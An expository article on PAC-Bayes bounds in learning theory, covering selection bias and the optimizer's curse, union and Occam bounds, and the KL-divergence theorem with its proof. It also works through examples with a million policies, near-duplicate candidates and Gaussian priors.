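# PAC-Bayes bounds: charging for selection by KL divergence instead of the number of candidates

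## Why does the best-scoring candidate disappoint, and what does counting candidates charge?

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory, which studies how well conclusions from a limited sample carry over to new cases. They apply when a person or program measures many options imperfectly and keeps the one that measured best. The winner's measurement is too high on average, and the theorems limit the excess. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds with high probability and up to a stated margin. "Bayes" refers to a probability distribution over the options that the user fixes before seeing the data. The theorems hold whether or not anyone believes in that distribution.

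Older bounds of this kind grow with the number of candidates. PAC-Bayes bounds replace that number with the KL divergence, which measures how far the final choice departs from the starting distribution. The same quantity is used as a penalty when fine-tuning language models.

### Candidates, scores and selection bias

A *candidate* is any option we could select, such as a restaurant, a set of network weights, or a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions). Its *true value*, which nobody observes directly, is its expected result on the measure that matters. Its *score* is the number we use to choose among candidates. The score can be an average over a finite sample or the output of a learned reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a result.

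Suppose a visitor to a city compares a hundred restaurants by the average of ten reviews each and books the one with the highest average. Some restaurants score well because the food is good, and others because their ten reviewers happened to be generous. The top restaurant probably benefited from both, but generous reviews won't make the visitor's meal any better. *Selection bias* is the amount by which the selected candidate's score exceeds its true value because the score decided the selection.

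The same thing happens to policies. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen language models rewrite their own task instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and a program scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. An instruction shapes how the model responds to every question, so each version is in effect a different policy. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The loop reused its selection questions every round, so these gaps come from many selections in a row.

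### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that selection alone is enough to produce a gap like this, without any faulty measurement. Even when each candidate's score is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, someone who picks the highest-scoring candidate should still expect it to fall short of its score on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that fits in a few lines. Call the candidate with the highest score W (for winner) and the candidate with the highest true value B (for best). They may or may not be the same candidate. Then

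score(W) − value(W) ≥ score(W) − value(B) ≥ score(B) − value(B).

The left inequality holds because B's true value is at least W's, and the right one holds because W's score is at least B's. B does not depend on the scores, so the last difference averages zero. The winner's average excess therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive if luck sometimes determines which candidate wins.

If M candidates have the same true value and each score carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the winner's score is the largest of M random draws. Smith and Winkler computed its average excess over the true value for up to ten candidates and found 0.85σ for three, 1.03σ for four and 1.54σ for ten. For 100 candidates, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives an average distance of 5.015σ between the largest and smallest draws. By symmetry, half of that, 2.51σ, lies above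 the mean. Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, calculated an average excess of 3.24σ for a thousand candidates.

The average of the largest draw has no simple exact formula, but it is at most σ√(2 ln M), where ln is the natural logarithm. The lecture notes *Gaussian Extreme Values* (2024) derive this bound from the average of the exponential of a Gaussian variable. For σ = 1 and any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest draw is one of M exponentials, so it is at most their sum, which has average M·exp(λ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the average of the largest draw is at most (ln M)/λ + λ/2. Choosing λ = √(2 ln M) minimizes this expression and gives the bound. The argument does not require the draws to be independent.

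| Candidates (M) | Winner's average excess | Ceiling √(2 ln M) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1.48σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 5.26σ |

The figure of 4.86σ comes from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* by DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014). They want people to stop using the ceiling as an approximation unless M is "fantastically large", but it is still valid as an upper bound. Searching more candidates makes the winner's score less trustworthy, but slowly, since going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only 1.62σ to the excess.

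Smith and Winkler call equal true values in a sense the worst case. If one candidate is far better than the rest, it wins nearly every time, and its score is then almost unbiased. They tested this with three candidates whose true values were evenly spaced. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the average excess from the 0.22σ first printed to 0.54σ for a gap of one standard deviation between neighbours, and from 0.05σ to 0.21σ for a gap of two. Real differences in quality therefore do shrink the bias, but less quickly than the original article reported.

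Shared errors also shrink the bias. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good candidates whose scores are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's score is too high on average. If the two errors are always the same, picking the higher score changes nothing and the bias is zero.

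Public rankings of AI models show how much these two effects can matter. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, which listed 173 models. The two leaders each solved 79.2% of the tasks. The standard error for a single model at that level is about 1.8 points, so if the 173 models were independent and equally able, the winner's score would be nearly 5 points too high. The paper estimated the actual overstatement at 0.9 points by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. This is smaller because most of the models were never in contention and all of them faced the same tasks. Even 0.9 points is not negligible, since the median increase in the record score in 2025 was 0.8 points.

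In some datasets the upward bias does not appear. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compared the estimated and reference values of policies on the same data an algorithm had used to learn them. The estimates were 6.9% and 23.6% too high on two datasets and slightly too low on two others. The average excess from selection cannot be negative when scores are unbiased, but other errors in the scores can hide it.

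### Is the choice itself a mistake?

Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the optimizer may be making good decisions, and that the mistake is to take the winning estimate at face value afterwards. If the scores are equally noisy and there is no other information, the top scorer is still the best pick. A reader compared the curse to bidding for a contract, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and stands to lose money. Gelman replied that this is the winner's curse, which has a similar mathematical structure.

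The inflated number does lead to bad decisions when someone compares it with a fixed alternative. Hu and Tang consider a proposed change that makes things worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. A rule that accepts any change with a positive measured gain will usually reject this one. When it does accept, the measured gain averages about half a standard deviation, but the real effect is a loss of a full standard deviation. In their experiments, most rewrites after the first were harmful, so this case is close to typical for such a loop.

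Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst starts from a probability distribution over true values, treats each score as noisy evidence, and ranks the candidates by their average true value given the scores. This pulls extreme scores back toward what was plausible beforehand, and if the distribution is right, the disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim asks where the distribution is supposed to come from. Learning theory's guarantees assume nothing about how true values are spread over the candidates, but they provide only a lower limit on the winner's true value instead of a corrected estimate.

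### Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

Suppose we fix a single policy before collecting any data, run it n times independently, and score it by its average reward, where each reward is between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the score exceeds the policy's true value by more than s is at most exp(−2ns²).

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, proves the equivalent statement for losses, where lower is better; for rewards the signs flip. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of exp(tn × error) is at most exp(nt²/8) for any t > 0, where the error is the score minus the true value. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with average A exceeds a level L with probability at most A/L. When the error exceeds s, the exponential exceeds exp(tns), so the probability of an error above s is at most exp(nt²/8 − tns). Setting t = 4s minimizes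 this bound, giving exp(−2ns²).

Now choose a tolerable failure probability δ, set exp(−2ns²) equal to it and solve for s. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true value ≥ score − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The margin is 0.039 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. A policy that scores 0.80 therefore has a true value of at least 0.761, with 95% confidence.

The inequality doesn't apply to a policy chosen based on the scores. It covers one fixed policy across all the samples that could have been drawn, but with selection, a different sample could have produced a different winner. Suppose twenty policies each have an independent 5% chance of a misleadingly high score. The chance that at least one gets such a score is 64%, and a policy that does tends to win. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that much of the early work on policy evaluation also assumed a policy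 fixed beforehand.

The classical repair is to demand that the guarantee hold for all candidates at once. If it holds for all of them it holds for the winner, whatever procedure picked it. The tool is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With M candidates, each failing with probability at most exp(−2ns²), the probability of any failure is at most M·exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to δ gives the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

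true value ≥ score − √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)).

The only change is that ln(1/δ) has become ln(M/δ), which equals ln M + ln(1/δ). Alquier attributes the extra ln M to having to learn which of M predictors is best. For a million policies, with n and δ as before, the margin grows from 0.039 to 0.092, so the winner with a score of 0.80 has a guaranteed value of only 0.708. Restoring the 0.039 margin would take about 5,600 runs per policy instead of 1,000.

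That margin is reasonable for a million candidates, and it is close to tight in the union bound's best case. If a million independent policies each succeed exactly half the time, the winner's score after 1,000 runs is about 0.077 too high on average, and a margin of about 0.084 would cover the excess 95% of the time. The union bound gives a margin of 0.092 without using any information about the policies.

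A practitioner could do without this theory by testing the winner on fresh data, which brings the margin back to that of a single candidate. *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of lecture notes on deep learning, accepts this and says the theory is useful instead for explaining which designs and algorithms generalize well. Testing on fresh data also has limits. A test set is no longer fresh once somebody uses it to choose a candidate, and Hu and Tang found that 64 untouched questions remove the average bias of a reported gain but leave single estimates off by about 6 points.

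### Where counting goes wrong

The term ln M depends only on the number of candidates, which causes three problems.

*An infinite class gets no bound.* A network with real-valued weights has uncountably many possible settings, so ln M is infinite. In principle, rounding the weights helps by making ln M finite. *Basics of generalization theory* considers networks with k weights of 8 bits each. There are at most 2 to the power 8k such networks, so ln M is at most about 5.5k. But rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 1 or more makes the bound *vacuous*, meaning it gives no information. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that happens at 361 weights, while large language models have billions.

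*The union bound counts near-duplicates as if they were distinct.* A million copies of one policy all get the same score, so there is nothing to select and a margin of 0.039 is enough. The union bound still gives 0.092, because it adds up the failure probabilities as though the copies could only fail on separate occasions. The lecture notes describe a partial fix for networks whose losses change little when their weights change little. It applies the union bound to a finite set of "fairly distinct" networks, chosen so that every other network is close to one of them, and adds a small allowance for the distance. The logarithm of the set's size still grows in proportion to the number of weights, and according to the notes, the resulting bound is often vacuous for deep networks.

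Adding a policy that nobody would choose widens the margin as much as adding a serious one. Say a designer has 1,000 sensible policies and the software adds 999,000 that press buttons at random. The margin rises from 0.070 to 0.092, although the random policies have no realistic chance of winning. The designer can remove them before the data come in, but removing them afterwards because they scored badly would itself be selection. The margin grows because this form of the union bound splits the failure probability δ equally among all the policies, however unpromising some of them are. The bound also holds with unequal shares.

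### KL divergence

A better charge would depend on how the choice relates to what was plausible before the data came in. Describe both as probability distributions over candidates. Let P be a distribution that someone fixes before seeing the scores, and Q the one from which they finally draw a candidate after seeing them. PAC-Bayes theory calls P the *prior* and Q the *posterior*, but Q need not come from Bayes' rule. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of Q from P is

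KL(Q‖P) = the sum over all candidates i of Q(i) · ln(Q(i)/P(i)).

The *density ratio* Q(i)/P(i) is how many times more likely candidate i is under Q than under P. The KL divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm over candidates drawn from Q. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits.

A prior gives each of four policies a probability of 0.25. After seeing the scores, someone raises the first policy's probability to 0.7 and lowers the other three to 0.1 each. The density ratio is 2.8 for the first policy and 0.4 for the others. The first contributes 0.7 × ln 2.8 = 0.72, and the other three contribute 0.3 × ln 0.4 = −0.27. Their sum is the KL divergence, 0.45 nats or 0.64 bits. Choosing the first policy with certainty would give a divergence of ln 4 = 1.39 nats, or 2 bits, which is the length of a label that distinguishes four options.

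The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same. It is infinite if any candidate has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P. Swapping P and Q changes the divergence in the example from 0.45 to 0.43 nats. The divergence can be finite even when there are infinitely many candidates. For a policy with one real-valued setting, it is half a nat when P is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is a Gaussian with mean 1 and the same standard deviation.

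PAC-Bayes bounds replace the union bound's ln M, where M is the number of candidates, with the KL divergence of the posterior (the distribution over candidates chosen after seeing the data) from the prior. With a million candidates and a uniform prior, putting all the posterior probability on one candidate gives a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, which equals ln M. The divergence is smaller if the posterior spreads its probability over several candidates, or if the prior already favoured the chosen one.

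## How does a PAC-Bayes bound replace the count with KL divergence?

Two changes to the union bound replace ln M with the KL divergence. First, the designer divides the failure probability δ unevenly among the candidates, so that the penalty depends on which candidate is selected. Second, the selector returns a probability distribution over candidates instead of a single candidate.

### Splitting the failure probability unevenly

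The union bound only requires the candidates' failure probabilities to add up to at most δ. Suppose a designer gives each candidate h a number P(h) before seeing any data, with the numbers adding up to at most 1, and allows h a failure probability of P(h)δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives each candidate its own margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

value(h) ≥ score(h) − √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

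Learning theorists call this an *Occam bound*. It replaces the union bound's ln M with ln(1/P(h)), and the two terms are equal when P(h) = 1/M for every candidate.

The designer with 1,000 sensible policies and 999,000 that press buttons at random got a margin of 0.092 for every policy by dividing δ equally (with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, as in all the figures below). If the designer reserves half of δ for the sensible policies, their margin falls to 0.073, close to the 0.070 they would have had alone. The margin for the random policies rises only to 0.094.

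The name refers to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, because ln(1/P(h)) acts as a description length. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) sets P(h) to 2 to the power −|h|, where |h| is the number of bits needed to name the candidate. These values of P(h) add up to at most 1 if no name is the beginning of another. For a candidate with a 20-bit name, ln(1/P(h)) is 20 ln 2, or about 13.9 nats, however many other candidates there are.

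The tutorial applies the idea to rules with d adjustable weights, most of which are zero. To describe such a rule, we state how many weights are nonzero, then give the position and b-bit value of each nonzero weight. With s nonzero weights, the charge is ln d + s(ln d + b ln 2). For a network with a million 8-bit weights, only ten of them nonzero, the charge is 207 nats, compared with 5.5 million nats if every setting of the weights gets an equal share. The 207-nat charge gives a margin of 0.32, which is wide but not vacuous.

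The list of candidates can even be infinite. If the k-th policy on the list gets P = 1/(k(k + 1)), the shares add up to 1. The thousandth policy then has a charge of 13.8 nats, about the same as each policy in a list of a million with equal shares.

The shares P(h) form the prior. A badly chosen prior makes the margin of the winner wide, but the guarantee is still true.

The union bound is still loose when many candidates behave almost identically. The argument also still fails for real-valued weights, because under a continuous prior such as a Gaussian, any exact setting of the weights has probability zero and so gets an infinite penalty.

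### Choosing a distribution instead of a winner

Now suppose the selector returns a distribution Q over candidates and draws one candidate from it. Let score(Q) be the average score of candidates drawn from Q, and let value(Q) be their average true value.

The Occam bound already covers this case, since it holds for every candidate and we can average it over Q. The charge is then the average of ln(1/P(h)) under Q, which splits into two parts:

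average of ln(1/P(h)) = KL(Q‖P) + average of ln(1/Q(h)).

The last term is the *entropy* of Q, which measures how widely Q spreads its probability. It is zero when Q is certain to pick one candidate and ln K when Q is uniform over K candidates. PAC-Bayes bounds account for selection with the KL divergence alone, so they leave out the entropy.

If the prior is uniform over a million policies and a selector spreads its choice evenly over 1,000 of them, the average Occam charge is 13.8 nats, but the KL divergence is only 6.9 nats. Near-duplicates therefore no longer cause trouble, because a selector can spread its probability over a thousand practically identical policies without lowering its score. If all million policies are copies of one, Q can equal the prior and the divergence is zero. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, likewise expects the gain over the Occam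 bound to come when Q covers exponentially many models with similar error rates.

The bound can also cover continuous classes. A single exact setting of the weights has prior probability zero, but a small region around it has positive probability, and a Q spread over that region can have a finite divergence from the prior.

### The theorem

Suppose each candidate's score is an average over n independent trials, with rewards between 0 and 1. The candidates may share the same trials, as when every policy answers the same test questions. Fix a prior P and a positive number λ before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

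value(Q) ≥ score(Q) − λ/(8n) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

Alquier proves this inequality along with the version for losses.

Each nat of KL divergence lowers the guaranteed reward by 1/λ, so a larger λ reduces the penalty for departing from the prior, but it also raises the fixed deduction λ/(8n). The total margin is smallest when λ = √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), where it equals √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). This is the union bound's margin with the KL divergence in place of ln M. However, λ has to be fixed before seeing the data, and its best value depends on Q, which the selector chooses afterward.

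With a uniform prior and a single winner, the KL divergence is ln M whichever candidate wins, so the designer knows the best λ in advance. The theorem then gives exactly the union bound. For a million policies, λ is 367 and the margin is 0.092, as before.

A wrong guess about λ usually doesn't widen the margin much. If the designer sets λ = 367 expecting a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, but the selector's divergence turns out to be 6.9, the margin is 0.073, compared with 0.070 for the best λ.

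### The proof

Let err(h) = score(h) − value(h) be the amount by which candidate h is overrated. The proof first uses Hoeffding's lemma to get an inequality for a fixed candidate, then extends it to candidates chosen using the data.

**One candidate.** Fix h before the data come in. By Hoeffding's lemma, averaging over all the samples that could have been drawn gives

average over samples of exp(λ·err(h)) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

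**The average under the prior.** The inequality holds for each candidate, so it also holds if we draw h at random from P and average over the draw:

average over h from P of [average over samples of exp(λ·err(h))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

**Swapping the averages.** The two averages can change places, because all the terms are positive and P is the same for every sample. Define

X = average over h from P of exp(λ·err(h)).

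X is a single number for each sample, and after the swap we know that its average over samples is at most exp(λ²/(8n)).

This step requires a prior independent of the data. If P changed with the sample, the left side would no longer be an average with fixed weights, and Hoeffding's lemma would not bound it. The theorem would also be false, because someone could find the winner from the data and then assign it prior probability 1. The divergence would be zero, and the bound would include no penalty for selection.

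**Changing from P to Q.** So far the candidates come from the prior, but we want a result about Q. The link is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any bounded function f of the candidates,

ln(average of exp(f) under P) = the largest value, over all Q, of [average of f under Q − KL(Q‖P)].

The proof only needs the left side to be at least as large as the bracket for every Q. To see this, restrict the average under P to candidates that Q can select, and rewrite it as an average under Q:

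average of exp(f) under P ≥ average under Q of exp(f(h) − ln(Q(h)/P(h))).

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore leaves the average of f − ln(Q/P) under Q on the right, which equals the average of f under Q minus the KL divergence. This is largest when Q is the prior reweighted by exp(f), a Gibbs distribution.

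Now use λ·err as the function f. For every Q,

λ(score(Q) − value(Q)) − KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln X.

**Markov's inequality.** X is positive, so the probability that it exceeds 1/δ times its average is at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, ln X is at most λ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ). Putting this into the previous line gives

λ(score(Q) − value(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + λ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ).

Dividing by λ and rearranging gives the theorem.

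The only random event in the proof is whether X is too large, and X does not involve Q. When X is small enough, the inequality holds for every Q simultaneously, including one chosen to make score(Q) as misleading as possible.

Using Jensen's inequality instead of Markov's at the end of the proof removes the ln(1/δ) term and gives a bound on the average selection bias. For a given selection rule, let D be the KL divergence averaged over samples. With the best λ, the average of score(Q) − value(Q) is at most √(D/(2n)). This bound has the same form as the ceiling σ√(2 ln M) for the largest of M Gaussian draws, with D in place of ln M. The average of n rewards between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), and substituting this for σ gives √(ln M/(2n)).

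### Why a change of distribution costs KL

The first three steps of the proof limit the average of exp(λ·err) under the prior, but large errors can still occur among candidates that the prior rarely picks. If the average is about 1, candidates with a total prior probability of one in a thousand can each have exp(λ·err) as large as 1,000, so each can be overrated by up to ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ.

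Someone drawing from the prior would draw from this group once in a thousand times, on average, and so lose little. A selector that looks for high scores is likely to end up there. Putting all its probability on the group raises the group's probability a thousandfold, so the KL divergence is at least ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats. The theorem deducts 6.9/λ for this, which is exactly the error that the group could have hidden. A group with a prior probability of one in a million could hide twice as large an error, and moving all the probability to it doubles the minimum KL divergence.

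*A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013) interprets the KL divergence as the information gained in specializing from P to Q, which normally comes from the sample. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (Catoni, 2007) shows that the divergence, averaged over samples, is at least the mutual information between the sample and the selected candidate, which is the average amount of information the candidate's identity gives about the sample. If the selector ignores the sample, the mutual information is zero and there is no selection bias, even with billions of candidates.

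### Bounds without λ

The simplest way to avoid committing to one λ is to allow several. The designer lists the values in advance and divides δ equally among them, which adds the logarithm of the number of values to the penalty. Alquier describes a list of powers of e between 1 and n. For n = 1,000 there are seven, so the penalty grows by ln 7, or 1.9 nats. The selector may then use whichever listed value gives the narrowest margin, which is 0.097 for a single winner among a million policies.

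The alternative is a theorem in which λ does not appear. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

value(Q) ≥ score(Q) − √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) gives this form for losses, crediting McAllester's 2003 theorem and Maurer's improvement of it. The penalty has an extra ln(2√n) compared with the one in the margin for the best λ, which is 4.1 nats for a thousand trials. The margin for a single winner among a million policies is then 0.102.

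The proof follows the same route but starts from a different exponential. Let kl(p, q) be the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. Maurer shows that, for any fixed candidate and at least eight trials, the average of exp(n·kl(score, value)) over samples is at most 2√n. Averaging under the prior, changing to Q and applying Markov's inequality then gives

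kl(score(Q), value(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

Pinsker's inequality, kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)², converts the result into the square-root form. This form is convenient but somewhat looser when scores are close to 0 or 1.

For rewards that are always 0 or 1, the average of the exponential is at least √n, so this proof cannot make the term with n much smaller. Maurer wondered whether the term could be removed altogether, and concluded that this would need a completely different approach, if it is possible at all.

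### Any Q, but only on average

Because the bound holds for all Q at once, it is valid however the selector chooses Q. The selector can try several algorithms on the same data, stop a search halfway, or compute the bound for many distributions and keep the one with the best guarantee. McAllester's 2003 paper points out that guarantees of this kind still hold when the search is incomplete, which matters because nobody can search the weights of a large network exhaustively. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) also identifies this freedom as the theory's appeal, and adds that the bound's tightness depends on the Q chosen.

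The prior P, and λ in the first form of the theorem, must be chosen independently of the data. If a designer sees a disappointing bound and then adjusts the prior using the same data, the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem bounds value(Q), an average over candidates. The average true value can be 0.7 even if Q picks a perfect policy 70% of the time and a worthless one otherwise. This variation hardly matters for an agent that draws a new policy from Q before every run, because value(Q) is then its expected reward. It matters more if someone draws one policy and deploys it permanently.

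Alquier also gives a version for a single candidate h drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw, h satisfies the same inequality with its log density ratio, ln(Q(h)/P(h)), in place of the KL divergence. The guarantee covers one draw by a selection rule specified in advance. Drawing twenty policies and keeping the one with the best score would add another round of selection, which the guarantee does not cover.

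The bound applies to an average over Q because its proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which compares averages under two distributions. In a continuous class, a Q that puts all its probability on one candidate has infinite divergence from a prior that gives every single candidate probability zero. But most people who train a network want one set of weights. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) converts the guarantee for Q into one for the single predictor at Q's mean by adding a penalty. Catoni suggests keeping Q so narrow that its members nearly always classify new cases as the intended rule does, though narrowing Q increases its divergence from the prior.

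### How the bounds developed

In 1991, Andrew Barron proved a bound, related to the Occam bound, on the average error of a model chosen by trading off fit against description length. His bound depends on the unknown true error rates, so a learner cannot compute it from the data. Researchers usually trace the PAC-Bayes approach to John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson's 1997 PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator.

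David McAllester presented the first PAC-Bayes theorems at a conference in 1998. The journal version, *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999), describes the motive as combining an informative prior with guarantees that hold whenever the data are independent draws from one distribution. The 1998 work included the Occam bound and a theorem for one kind of Q, in which the selector picks a set of candidates and keeps the prior's relative weights inside it. The KL divergence of such a Q from the prior is the logarithm of one over the set's prior probability. Another 1999 paper allowed any Q, and the 2003 article simplified the proof and improved the constants with the help of Robert Schapire.

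John Langford and Matthias Seeger developed the version with kl(score, value) in the early 2000s, and Maurer's note, which first circulated in 2004, reduced its dependence on n. For a single winner among a million policies, McAllester's 1999 theorem gives a margin of 0.145, the 2003 theorem gives 0.113, and Maurer's gives 0.102. The original union bound still gives a smaller margin here, 0.092, because a point mass has no entropy to reduce the KL term.

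Olivier Catoni worked out the form with a fixed λ in a 2003 preprint and extended it in the 2007 monograph. The main formula in the proof is much older than these bounds. According to Alquier, Solomon Kullback already had it for finite sets, and Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved the general case.

### Is it only a union bound?

*PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (van Erven, 2014) describes at least one form of PAC-Bayes bound as a "continuous union bound". The Occam bound divides δ among separate candidates, and the PAC-Bayes theorem extends this idea to classes where no single candidate can receive a share. When Q is a point mass on a countable set, the theorem reduces to the Occam bound, which is probably the easiest way to remember where the KL divergence comes from.

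Alquier notes that Catoni considers the bounds to be more than that. The proof offers some support for this view, since it controls one average over all the candidates instead of adding up their individual failure probabilities. Controlling the average removes the entropy of Q from the penalty.

Catoni's own work goes further by using *localized* priors. The prior can't depend on the sample, but it can depend on the candidates' true values. Catoni therefore multiplies each candidate's prior probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its true value, which leaves poor candidates with very little of the prior. This prior can't be computed because the true values are unknown, but Catoni derives an upper limit on the divergence from it that uses only the data. In the example with 999,000 button-pressing policies, the designer had to recognize those policies as hopeless beforehand to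 give them small shares. Localization has a similar effect without anyone having to identify them.

The technique can also make the bounds shrink faster as the sample grows. *Risk bounds in linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation* (2009) uses it to remove a logarithmic factor. However, Catoni warns that the more sophisticated bounds are usually better only for large samples, because their constants are looser, and advises practitioners to try the simplest ones first.

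## What does the KL charge come to in worked cases, and who picks the prior?

Suppose a designer has a million candidate policies and no reason to favour any of them, so the prior gives each a probability of one in a million. The designer scores each policy on 1,000 trials with rewards between 0 and 1, and accepts a failure probability of δ = 0.05. The margin of the bound without λ is then √((KL + 7.1)/2,000), where 7.1 nats is ln(2√n/δ).

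### A million policies

The table compares three selectors: one that ignores the scores, one that draws uniformly from the 1,000 best scorers, and one that picks the top scorer.

| What the selector does | KL (nats) | Margin | Average bias if all policies are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from all million | 0 | 0.060 | 0 |
| Draws from the best 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.084 | 0.053 |
| Takes the winner | 13.8 | 0.102 | 0.077 |

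The last column assumes that every policy succeeds exactly half the time, independently of the others. The margins are larger than these biases partly because they have to hold in 95% of samples, not just on average.

The winner's margin is slightly worse than the union bound's 0.092, because choosing a single winner does not reduce the selection charge and the bound without λ adds 4.1 nats. To offset those 4.1 nats, the selector has to spread its choice evenly over at least 2√n policies, here 64.

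Spreading also lowers the average score, and the guarantee is that score minus the margin. Drawing from the best 1,000 policies gives a better guarantee than taking the winner only if their average score is within about 0.018 of the winner's. If all the policies are equally good, their average is about 0.024 below the winner's score, and the guarantee is roughly 0.47 either way.

### Near-duplicates

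Now suppose the million policies fall into 100 groups of 10,000, and the policies within a group behave almost identically. The selector finds the winning group and picks a policy from it uniformly at random. The KL divergence is then ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, which gives a margin of 0.077.

A designer who knew about the groups could have kept one policy from each and used the union bound on 100 candidates. Alquier works through that case with the same n and δ and gets a margin just under 0.062. The PAC-Bayes margin is somewhat wider, but the bound holds even if the selector discovers the groups only while looking at the scores.

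The groups can also differ in size. A group's KL charge is the logarithm of one over its share of the prior, so the charge is larger for behaviour that fewer candidates share. A group of only ten policies would have a charge of 11.5 nats and a margin of 0.097.

### A badly placed prior

If the designer replaces the uniform prior with a confident guess that gives the eventual winner a probability of 10⁻¹², the KL divergence for selecting that winner is 27.6 nats and the margin is 0.132. The KL divergence is twice what it would be under the uniform prior, but the margin is less than a third larger because the bound takes a square root.

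The designer can protect against a bad guess by giving half of the prior to the guess and spreading the other half evenly over the million policies. Every policy then has a probability of at least one in two million, so the KL charge is at most 14.5 nats whichever policy wins, and the margin is at most 0.104. When the guess is good, splitting the prior adds at most ln 2, or 0.7 nats, to the charge. If the guess gave the winner a probability of 1 in 100, the margin would rise from 0.077 to 0.079. Alquier does the same to combine several sets of predictors, each with its own prior. Selecting from a set that holds a share p of the total prior then adds ln(1/p) to the charge.

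### Continuous settings

Let each policy have d real-valued settings. The prior P is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the selector chooses a Gaussian Q centred on a point m with standard deviation s. The divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·(s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1),

where ‖m‖ is the distance of m from zero. The first term charges for moving away from the centre of the prior, and the second for being more or less precise than the prior.

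With ten settings, σ = 1, and a Q whose centre has moved by one standard deviation in every setting, the move adds 5 nats to the KL divergence. If Q is as wide as the prior, nothing else adds to the divergence, and the margin is 0.078. At s = 0.1 the total is 23 nats and the margin is 0.123, and at s = 0.01 they are 46 nats and 0.163. Each further decimal place of precision adds about 2.3 nats per setting, or ln 10, which is also what writing down one more digit adds in an Occam bound.

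As s approaches zero, ln(σ²/s²) grows without limit, so the selector has to randomize. How much randomizing lowers the average score depends on how sensitive the score is to the settings. Alquier shows that if moving the settings a distance r changes the score by at most L·r, randomizing lowers the average score by at most L·s·√d. With s = 1/√n, or about 0.032, the loss in this example is at most 0.1L. The divergence is 35 nats and the margin is 0.144.

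In high dimensions, specifying every setting precisely makes the divergence too large for a useful bound. With 1,000 settings, each moved by one standard deviation, and s = 0.1, the divergence is about 2,300 nats. The margin then exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous.

The designer also has to choose the prior's width, σ. In the ten-setting example with s = 0.1, a prior that is ten times too wide raises the KL divergence from 23 to 41 nats, while one that is ten times too narrow raises it to 500, because the distance term grows with the square of ‖m‖/σ. Alquier suggests using a Student distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so that the bound depends on distance only through its logarithm.

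### Can the designer choose the prior afterwards?

The prior only has to be independent of the data used to compute the scores, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) points out, so a designer may base it on simulations, an earlier training run on other data, or a hunch.

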